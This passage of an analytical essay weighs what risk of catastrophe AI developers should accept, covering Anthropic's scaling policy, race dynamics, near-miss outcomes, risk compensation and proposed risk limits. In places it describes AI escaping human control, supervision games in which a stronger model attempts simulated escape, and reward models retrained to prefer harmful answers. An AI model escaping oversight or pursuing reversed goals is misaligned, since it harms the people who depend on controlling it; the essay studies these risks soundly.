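In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

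Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not yet provide the protection a model required. It would test a model each time the model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power that would make a model dangerous. If a model passed the warning point just after one test, its computing power would therefore still have to grow about 1.5-fold after the next test to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

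The policy set no acceptable probability of catastrophe. In the break-even calculation, a more dangerous rival raises the risk that a careful project should accept. Anthropic, however, refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background danger, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The policy allowed one exception based on break-even reasoning, for an emergency much more extreme than an ordinary competitor with lower standards. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments.

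Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's scaling policy. Anthropic replaced the pledge when it rewrote the policy in 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Whether to enter at all

An invented example shows why the decision to found a company needs its own calculation. Suppose that if a careful project never enters the field, there is a 0.3 chance that a rival launches early, with a 70% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise someone launches later, by which time the risk is down to 5%. The chance of a good outcome is

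0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.755.

Now suppose that the project does enter. It draws money and talent into the field, the rival hurries, and nobody waits for the later and safer launch. Half the time the project launches first, with a 20% risk, and half the time the rival does, with the same 70% as before. The chance of a good outcome falls to

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

Although entering was a mistake, the project's leaders should launch once their AI is ready. If they wait, the rival may launch first. In the original fast-rival example, waiting gives a 0.56 chance of a good outcome and launching gives 0.80. The leaders might well conclude that founding the company was a good thing. They would be wrong, because the 0.80 applies only in the half of cases where their AI is ready first, and because their own entry helped to make waiting so dangerous.

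A project that makes the field safer as well as faster may still do more good than harm:

| What the project does | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.755 |
| Enters and speeds up the field | 0.55 |
| Enters, speeds up the field, but halves both launch risks | 0.775 |
| Enters without speeding up the field, and cuts the rival's risk to 60% | 0.785 |

If the project speeds up the field and leaves the rival's risk at 70%, entering is justified only if the project launches first at least 91% of the time. If it launches first only half the time, its influence has to lower the rival's risk to 29%. If the project doesn't speed up the field, even a small improvement in the rival's safety is enough to justify entering. Suppose the founders expect the last row of the table if they don't speed up the field and the second row if they do. They should enter only if the chance of speeding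 it up is below about 13%.

Even if a company should not have been founded, it does not follow that it should close. Closing helps only if its rivals slow down too. If the project shut down after the field had sped up, and the rival carried on, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.30.

### Did the careful companies speed up the field?

The most direct evidence concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained before Anthropic existed. According to Anthropic, several members of its founding team worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The team then led the effort to build GPT-3, partly because of that result. Safety was one of the team's motives, since an AI that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with human values. So people worried about AI risk helped show the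 whole industry what to spend its money on. But the computing power going into the largest models was already growing tenfold a year, and somebody else might have made the same discovery soon afterwards.

Competitors have also reacted to one another. Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This probably delayed the race a little. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critical account, which claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities. Beginning with Claude 3 Opus, the company released models that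 it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the account is right, Anthropic changed its behaviour, but that doesn't show how much faster its rivals moved as a result.

All of this is weak evidence for the figure the entry example needs. It shows who acted and in what order, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly Google and others would have moved without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google had the money and researchers to build large models by itself, though it may have lacked a reason to hurry.

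### The case against racing

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed the claim that nobody can hold AI back. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argued that people worried about the danger had been too quick to dismiss slowing AI development. Countries have held back other technologies, such as human cloning, that someone had a reason to want. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because nobody gains from winning if the winner's AI kills the winner too.

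Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop the case against racing for states, whose leaders often use the same argument as the companies. They begin with the view that they want to refute. On that view, AGI is feasible soon, and it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. A country's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or soon will be. They turn this into payoffs for a state choosing whether to race, and then revise the payoffs twice:

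| Payoff to a state if | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they attack is right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than that view allows | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning also brings less of an advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision is based on several dangers that good engineering alone would not remove. Even if every AI did what its owner wanted, a malicious group could use one to seize power. A country that was falling behind could start a war to avoid being dominated, and competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Dealing with these problems takes laws, treaties and public debate, which a faster AI programme doesn't speed up much.

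The second revision reflects doubts about whether the winner could dominate anyone. A country might need to be many steps ahead to do so, and rivals can catch up by stealing the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, while keeping out the best-resourced states requires a 5. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

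Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that's true, since a state whose opponent holds back gets 3 either way. But if the opponent races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so on these payoffs racing never does worse and sometimes does better. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the opponent. Suppose the opponent is 40% likely to race if the state holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and racing is worth less only if it makes the opponent more than 60% likely to race. The 60% is only an illustration, because they ask readers to trust the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. They also mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a race between both states could be worth less than 0, and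 the payoffs would favor holding back even if racing didn't provoke the opponent.

Their argument about safety research bears directly on Anthropic. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that it knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and testing shows how close the developer is to its limit. Neither is enough unless the developer can stop when it reaches the limit, an ability that Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". A race weakens that ability, so it makes much of the safety research that companies do at the frontier less useful, even though those companies cite the race as their reason for being there. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

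Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss deterrence and cooperation as alternatives. States could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a superintelligence, but the two doubt that this would work for long, because better algorithms will eventually remove the need for large data centres that a rival can find and attack. Deterrence could also escalate into nuclear war. They prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce, but leave open how likely states are to reach them.

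*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race whatever happens, because its two authors don't think any opponent is. Altman's email began from something close to that certainty, so anyone who accepts his first premise can agree with much of the paper and still want to build AGI. In 2025, the authors thought no race between states had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading countries.

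Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They identify three dangers in such a race. The first is that a state that races may lose. The second is that it may cause a war, because AI programmes are harder to count than missiles, and two rivals can each believe that they are ahead or about to fall fatally behind. The third is losing control of the AI, which threatens the winner as much as the loser. They concede that a government might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make it less likely to attack a rival's programme but also less likely to guard against an AI that escapes control.

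Rendall and colleagues also answer the best argument for racing carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States build up a large lead so that it could "cash in" part of it later, spending the extra time on safety. This makes sense in the race models, where a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China doesn't attack while it falls behind and the American government wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the government would want to. A careful company that hopes to win faces a similar problem, because by the time it has a lead, its investors and its government may want to use it for something else.

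### What the defenders answer

One reply is that a company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone. Anthropic hoped that its scaling policy would inspire policymakers and other companies, and it welcomed the British government's support for the same approach in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within about eight months, which is reasonable evidence that a company's example can influence its competitors. But Anthropic credits the framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested other organisations' models and did not compete to build them. Perhaps the idea would have spread more slowly without a leading company to adopt it first. If a leading company later weakens its policy, though, others may do the same.

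The other reply is that safety research needs the strongest models. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable systems, and Anthropic has said much the same about its own. Both companies have an interest in believing this, but it is plausible, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously too. In the entry example, this research would have to halve the launch risks, and it would have to reach the rival as well. If it cut only the project's own risk, from 20% to zero, and the field still sped up, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.65, below the 0.755 from staying out.

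Some people have joined these companies despite thinking that the companies should not be taking these risks. Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In an essay on the move, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no private company, including Anthropic, should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. By 2025, a person deciding whether to work at Anthropic could not choose whether it should exist, and one more employee affects the speed of the race far less than a new competitor does.

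## How a safety effort can make the bad outcome likelier or worse

Work meant to make AI safer might instead make the outcome worse. An AI with almost the right values might do worse things than one with entirely wrong values. A safer design might lead somebody to launch a system they would otherwise have left switched off, and some precautions might only postpone a failure until the AI is powerful enough to make it fatal. People who join an AI company to make its systems safer, as Carlsmith did, usually assume that at worst their work will fail to help. The break-even comparison rests on the same assumption, because it counts safety work only as lowering the launch risk.

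### Near misses

A "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, would be dangerous for the same reasons as the machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, but it would have no particular reason to create anything that can suffer. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with nearly human values could be worse, because it might fill the universe with minds and treat them badly. He calls this a "near miss" and gives two examples. In SignFlip, developers give an AI a perfect description of what humanity values, but a stray minus sign makes it pursue the opposite, and it spreads torment through every galaxy it can reach. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of creatures with something like severe depression. Tomasik expects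 suffering to be much less concentrated in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because it is only a by-product.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers training a language model on people's ratings accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, but the same bug reversed another term in a way that kept the model writing natural language. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The bug shows that training can optimize a model quite precisely for the wrong goal. It is less informative about a superintelligence, because this model was weak and anyone who read its output could see the mistake.

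A small chance of a near miss can change the break-even risk a lot. Let extinction have a value of 0 and a good future a value of 1, and suppose that launching now carries a 1% chance of a near miss with a value of −10. If p is still the total launch risk, including that 1%, the expected value of launching is

(1 − p) + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.9 − p.

The break-even risk is now 0.9 − W, ten points lower than before. For the project with the slow rival, it falls from 11.5% to 1.5%, and the near miss alone uses up one point of that 1.5%.

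This assumes that nobody causes a near miss if the project waits. If instead the project's own later launch had the same 1% chance of a near miss, and the rival's cruder AI had none, W would fall too, and the break-even risk would drop only from 11.5% to 10.5% with the slow rival, or from 44% to 38% with the fast one. The chance of a near miss is therefore a strong reason to wait if more time would remove it, but a weaker one if the project would face the same chance later.

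The value of −10 is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If a near miss were a thousand times as bad as a good future is good, a 0.01% chance would have the same effect. Tomasik gives a more extreme example for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, there would be far more suffering to add than to prevent. The existence of values that oppose suffering would then do more harm than good if the chance of SignFlip were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't commit to its conclusion.

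Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment research improves. The risk is roughly zero if nobody aims the AI at human values, and zero if they aim it perfectly. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on. But he isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering than the alternatives. A paperclip maximizer might simulate creatures in agony if that were useful to it, while a nearly friendly AI might at least avoid the worst kinds of torture. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that a superintelligence could also prevent suffering on an astronomical scale.

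The best reply is that developers can choose designs far from these outcomes. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. A "hyperexistential risk" is a risk of something worse than everyone dying quickly. He thought any AI powerful enough to save the world would be one fault away from one that could destroy it. But most faults would kill us rather than do something worse, and an AI can aim for the worst possible outcome only if it has the information to identify it, so designers can leave that information out. This would also protect against extortion, since an enemy's AI could learn exactly what to threaten from a complete account of human values.

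He considered making the AI regard a meaningless event, such as a certain string of characters being written on paper, as the worst possible outcome. If its goals were then reversed, it would cover the universe in paper bearing that string. He thought this decoy would fail because the AI would notice that the decoy was the only reason anyone would ever cause the event, and would leave it out of its successor. He preferred to build an early AI that did limited tasks and never learned human values in full. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them could give death and everything worse than death the same label.

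One reader objected that if such an AI ever had to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which. Another doubted that a machine could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. That doubt is stronger now that companies train models on huge amounts of human writing, which describes both. Developers can hardly keep knowledge of what people hate out of a model, so they would have to stop it from becoming a goal.

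*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) has some evidence on how easily a goal can reverse. It studies reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Reward models retrained on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance to prefer harmful answers also came to prefer them on general questions. This didn't happen when both answers were sound and the training favoured the politer one. Ordinary language models trained on the same pairs were much less affected. The system meant to represent what people want may therefore be unusually easy to reverse, at least when someone deliberately trains it on bad examples. We would learn more from experiments with accidental errors, especially if they measured how often a fault produces the opposite of the intended goal and how often it produces nonsense.

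### Risk compensation

People may take more risks with something once it becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation, and Binder noticed that it could apply to launching a superintelligence. In his example, humanity faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year and should accept a risk of about 1% to launch, but a government that puts the yearly danger to itself at 1% would accept about 9%.

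Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and a government feels that threatened for the next five years. The risk is still about 12% when the crisis ends, so the government does not launch during it. If it then waits until the risk is 1%, the chance of a good future is about 96%. Now suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8% immediately. The government launches during the crisis, and the chance of a good future falls to 92%.

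The technique does harm here only because the government would otherwise have waited for something much safer. If the government felt permanently threatened, it would have launched eight years later even without the technique, at a risk of about 9%. The technique would then raise the chance of a good future from 90% to 92%.

The economist Philip Trammell showed in *Notes on risk compensation* that safety work can backfire even with a single developer and no crisis. In his model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then chooses how powerful a system to deploy, C. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S). The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

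exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

A little more power raises the value of surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops where these are equal, at C = S − k, and deploys nothing if S is below k. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Power the lab chooses (C) | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if C can't go above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
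| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 10% |

Doubling S from 2 to 4 would cut the risk from 39% to 22% if the lab kept its system the same. Instead the lab triples the system's power, and the risk rises to 53%. By the lab's own standards, the extra power is worth the extra danger.

This result depends on the lab always wanting more power. Once it reaches a limit, as in the last column, further safety work lowers the risk. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. After aeroplanes became safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

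Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. A 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The effect seems to be especially strong in NASCAR races, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. A race between AI developers looks more like NASCAR than like passenger aviation. Trammell guesses that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement, but he doesn't know how large the effect is for AI.

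Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving some safety problems can increase the danger from others. Company leaders and governments can see "legible" problems and probably won't allow a launch until someone solves them. "Illegible" problems are too obscure to stop a launch. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the launch forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Suppose a legible problem would delay a launch for ten years, and researchers would use those years to cut the risk from an illegible problem from 30% to 10%. Solving the legible problem today would then allow a launch while that risk is still 30%. Wei Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is almost as good as solving them.

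The best reply to Trammell and Wei Dai is that if developers would go ahead at full speed anyway, safety work can't speed them up, and making their systems safer makes everyone safer. One commenter doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai also mentions Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve some visible problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

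How much safety work leads developers to take more risk depends on how far they are holding back for safety, which can change. The most useful evidence would come from companies that had delayed a system because of a known danger. A fix reduced the risk if the company then released that same system, but it may not have if the company used it to justify a much more powerful one. The effect could take years to appear, so a researcher learns little from seeing no change a month after publishing a safety paper.

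### The argument that safety only postpones disaster

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), go further and argue that safety measures for AI may be harmful in general. They ask readers to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They think AI may be in the same position, and they argue from four premises:

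1. Certain Failure: an AI safety failure will happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common Decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

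It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time. It still applies to AI even if safety measures make disasters rarer, because the first disaster would then come later, when the AI is more powerful.

Cappelen and his co-authors discuss three replies. One, "Optimism", rejects Certain Failure on the grounds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety needs precise control, while a powerful system can do damage at random, and that even if the AI itself helps with safety, its capacity for harm will at times outpace its safety.

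"Mitigation" is like putting a net under a climber on the assumption that she will fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people as prevention, and that nobody can reverse deaths. They concede that some measures do both, like handles on a rock face, which make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab if she falls.

Cappelen and colleagues consider an objection they call "Holism", which is that we should consider later failures as well as the first. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, because the town is now attacked first, but you should obviously save it. They reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain the way the later attacks are, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They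 admit that such cases are complicated. They present Holism as an objection to Comparison, but the example is a counterexample to Getting Worse, because saving the village makes the first disaster larger and the total harm smaller.

Certain Failure is the weakest premise. It treats the danger from AI as a state risk that never ends, whereas the break-even comparison treats a launch as a step that humanity might get through safely. The danger could fade, as could the background hazard that Binder assumed would last forever. If the chance of a first failure is 10% this year and halves each year after, the chance that one ever happens is only about 19%. So the argument about fallible people works only if people remain responsible for safety indefinitely and the risk stops falling. A friendly superintelligence might take over the job, or people might stop building more powerful systems.

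Getting Worse is also doubtful, because an industry might continue after an accident, unlike the climber, who stops after her fall. Suppose an early accident has a 20% chance of persuading people to give up superintelligence for good, and that otherwise they carry on until an AI kills everyone. Withholding safety measures then gives humanity a 20% chance of survival, but the accident still happens. If safety measures would give humanity a better chance than that, we should provide them.

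Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-meant alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. His argument doesn't depend on the AI escaping control, because he thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to make other dangerous technologies. An AI that reliably does what its users ask is easier to sell and also more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

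The history of serious AI accidents could help show how far the climber comparison applies. If accidents become rarer at each level of capability, and developers change course after the small ones, then safety work is doing more than postponing a disaster. It would be a bad sign if small failures disappeared because developers had trained away the symptoms, since the cause could remain in more powerful systems and people would have lost the warning those failures gave.

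## The risk levels people have named, 2022 to 2026

Many people have published their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Far fewer have said what probability they would accept, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may be trying to stop AI or may be building it. The limits people have named range from one in a billion to one in two. The highest is from Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic about AI than almost anyone else in the field. A calculation in Bostrom's 2026 paper favours launching at risks as high as 97%.

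### Yudkowsky's 50%

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that could carry out a decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was not asking for a proof of safety, or for an AI that matched human values exactly. Twenty years earlier, he had resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe to do so.

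He called the decisive task a "pivotal act", meaning something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He compared a weak AI to a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't stop a rival from causing a disaster six months later.

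So Yudkowsky offered to accept a 50% risk only for an AI that would end the danger from all the others. That condition can greatly raise the risk worth accepting. In the earlier example of a project with a fast rival, the break-even risk was 44% if a successful launch stopped the rival and about 3.4% if it didn't.

He was comparing the offer with an alternative he considered worse. He thought an AI built with the methods of 2022 would almost certainly kill everyone, and he expected somebody to build it. If holding back leaves a 1% chance of survival, the break-even risk is 99%, and a limit of 50% is well below that.

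He also doubted that a project would spend long near 50%. He wrote that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the risk below near certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably get below 5% with only slightly more effort. Nesov had argued much the same in 2008. If this is right, it will hardly matter whether a project's limit is 50% or 10%. If the risk instead falls steadily with effort, as Legg supposed, a project with a 50% limit could stop at 45% when a few more years of work would have brought the risk down to 20%.

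### Why he also wants a ban

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and demanded a worldwide halt. On the book's website, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that they don't think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Someone who would accept a 50% risk should still oppose launching any available AI if they believe the risk from each is close to 100%.

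Invented numbers show how the two positions fit together. Suppose any superintelligence built soon is 99% likely to kill everyone. A campaign for a global ban has only a 10% chance of succeeding, but a successful ban would give humanity an 80% chance of a good future. If the campaign fails, somebody launches. Then

W = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089.

Campaigning is nearly nine times better than launching, even though the campaign will probably fail. If an AI had only a 50% risk and could stop the others, launching it would be better than campaigning. A person can hold both views without changing their attitude to risk.

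Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a ban would only leave AI to whoever ignored it. In 2022 he still thought that restraint by the most powerful developers would merely delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement aimed at stopping both, with a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

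The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic involved, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new models of a size that companies had already trained. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they would let people build stronger AI within these limits. People could keep using existing models.

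The halt would last until developers had solved the critical alignment problems and could build superintelligence without catastrophic risks, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that set two conditions for lifting a prohibition: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. These conditions leave scientists and the public to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Giving the public a say also answers part of the objection about consent. But the conditions would be hard to meet while some experts think the risk is negligible and others think disaster is nearly certain.

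Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", so their argument doesn't rely on Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They point out that governments take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They reject 10% because they think a halt could work, whereas Yudkowsky, their colleague and MIRI's founder, was accepting 50% in place of near-certain death. They admit that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and that a halt would mean giving up the American lead and some benefits of AI. Their argument gives little guidance to a developer who is sure that no halt is coming.

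### Compton's three in a million

The best-known low limit comes from the atomic bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's account of her 1959 interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

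There are good reasons to doubt this story. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, replied in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." A report by Teller and two colleagues had found that burning air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. That physics argument doesn't produce odds to compare with a limit. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said Compton never saw his calculations or the better ones that followed. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

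The number has also changed in the retelling. Buck wrote three in a million, and Horgan gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which calls the story apocryphal, gives three in 100,000. The largest of these is 90 times the smallest, even though people cite the figure as a model of careful calculation.

If Compton did set such a limit, he had a rival in mind. According to Buck, he said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Suppose the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. Setting the limit at three in a million would then mean judging extinction to be about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. That judgment is defensible on the impersonal view, since people might eventually overthrow the Nazis but could not recover from extinction.

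An AI developer can't copy this reasoning if the rival's AI might also kill everyone. Extinction could then follow from either holding back or launching, so treating it as 33,000 times worse counts against both choices. The decision depends on which choice makes extinction less likely, and that may be launching even when the risk is very high.

### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and one of Engels's co-authors, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of superintelligence, as Compton supposedly did for the bomb. He and his colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own figure is 90%. He told companies that "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and he hopes that if several companies calculated the number in an agreed way, the results would create political pressure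 for safety rules.

It isn't clear that anyone can calculate a Compton constant for AI yet. Engels and colleagues made a start with games in which weaker AI systems try to supervise a stronger one. They estimated that if the stronger system were 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess, supervision would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debating game and 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape. They describe these games as simplified, and a language model instructed to play at escaping is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The physicists of the 1940s had a theory that covered their whole problem. Until AI researchers have one, a company's Compton constant will mostly be a judgement made by people who want to launch.

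Engels and colleagues also ask what happens if people run the risk repeatedly. If control has a chance p of failing for good each time, and a new occasion comes at every interval τ, the chance of still being in control after a time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

This falls to one half after a time of τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p), which they call the control half-life. With one dangerous new system each year, the results are:

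| Risk from each new system | Years until the chance of having kept control is one half |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 69 |
| Three in a million | 231,000 |
| One in 100 million | 69 million |

A limit therefore also needs to specify how often a developer may take the risk. Under Binder's model, a single launch with a 1% risk could be worth taking. If the risk were 1% every month, which is one proposed ceiling, the chance of disaster would pass 50% in less than six years. The formula assumes that a success doesn't make the next occasion safer, so it doesn't apply to a friendly superintelligence that ends the danger.

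### Reactors, aircraft and Russell's limits

Engels and colleagues report that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, and aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. These limits are less strict than they look. A hundred reactors at the limit would have about one core-damage accident per century, and an aircraft at its limit that flew 3,000 hours a year would have roughly a 3% chance of a fatal accident each year. Anyone who proposes a much lower limit for the risk of extinction has to justify it by how much worse extinction would be than these accidents.

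In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasons that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Tanit Koch, a columnist for *The New World*, reports that he started from one in a million a year for a meltdown and arrived at one in 100 million for extinction. Russell wants each developer to prove, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control is below a fixed limit. He has also asked governments to set a separate limit for each kind of consequence, according to NDTV.

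Russell's step from a limit on meltdown risk to a limit on extinction risk is imprecise. A very bad meltdown might kill 10,000 people. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, so a limit that shrank in proportion to the deaths would fall from one in ten million to about one in eight trillion. Russell's limit allows more risk than that. He also says that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but the 10% risk that some company leaders have mentioned is ten million times his looser limit. These problems don't weaken his main point, because any limit in this range would rule out what the companies are doing.

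### What the builders' estimates mean

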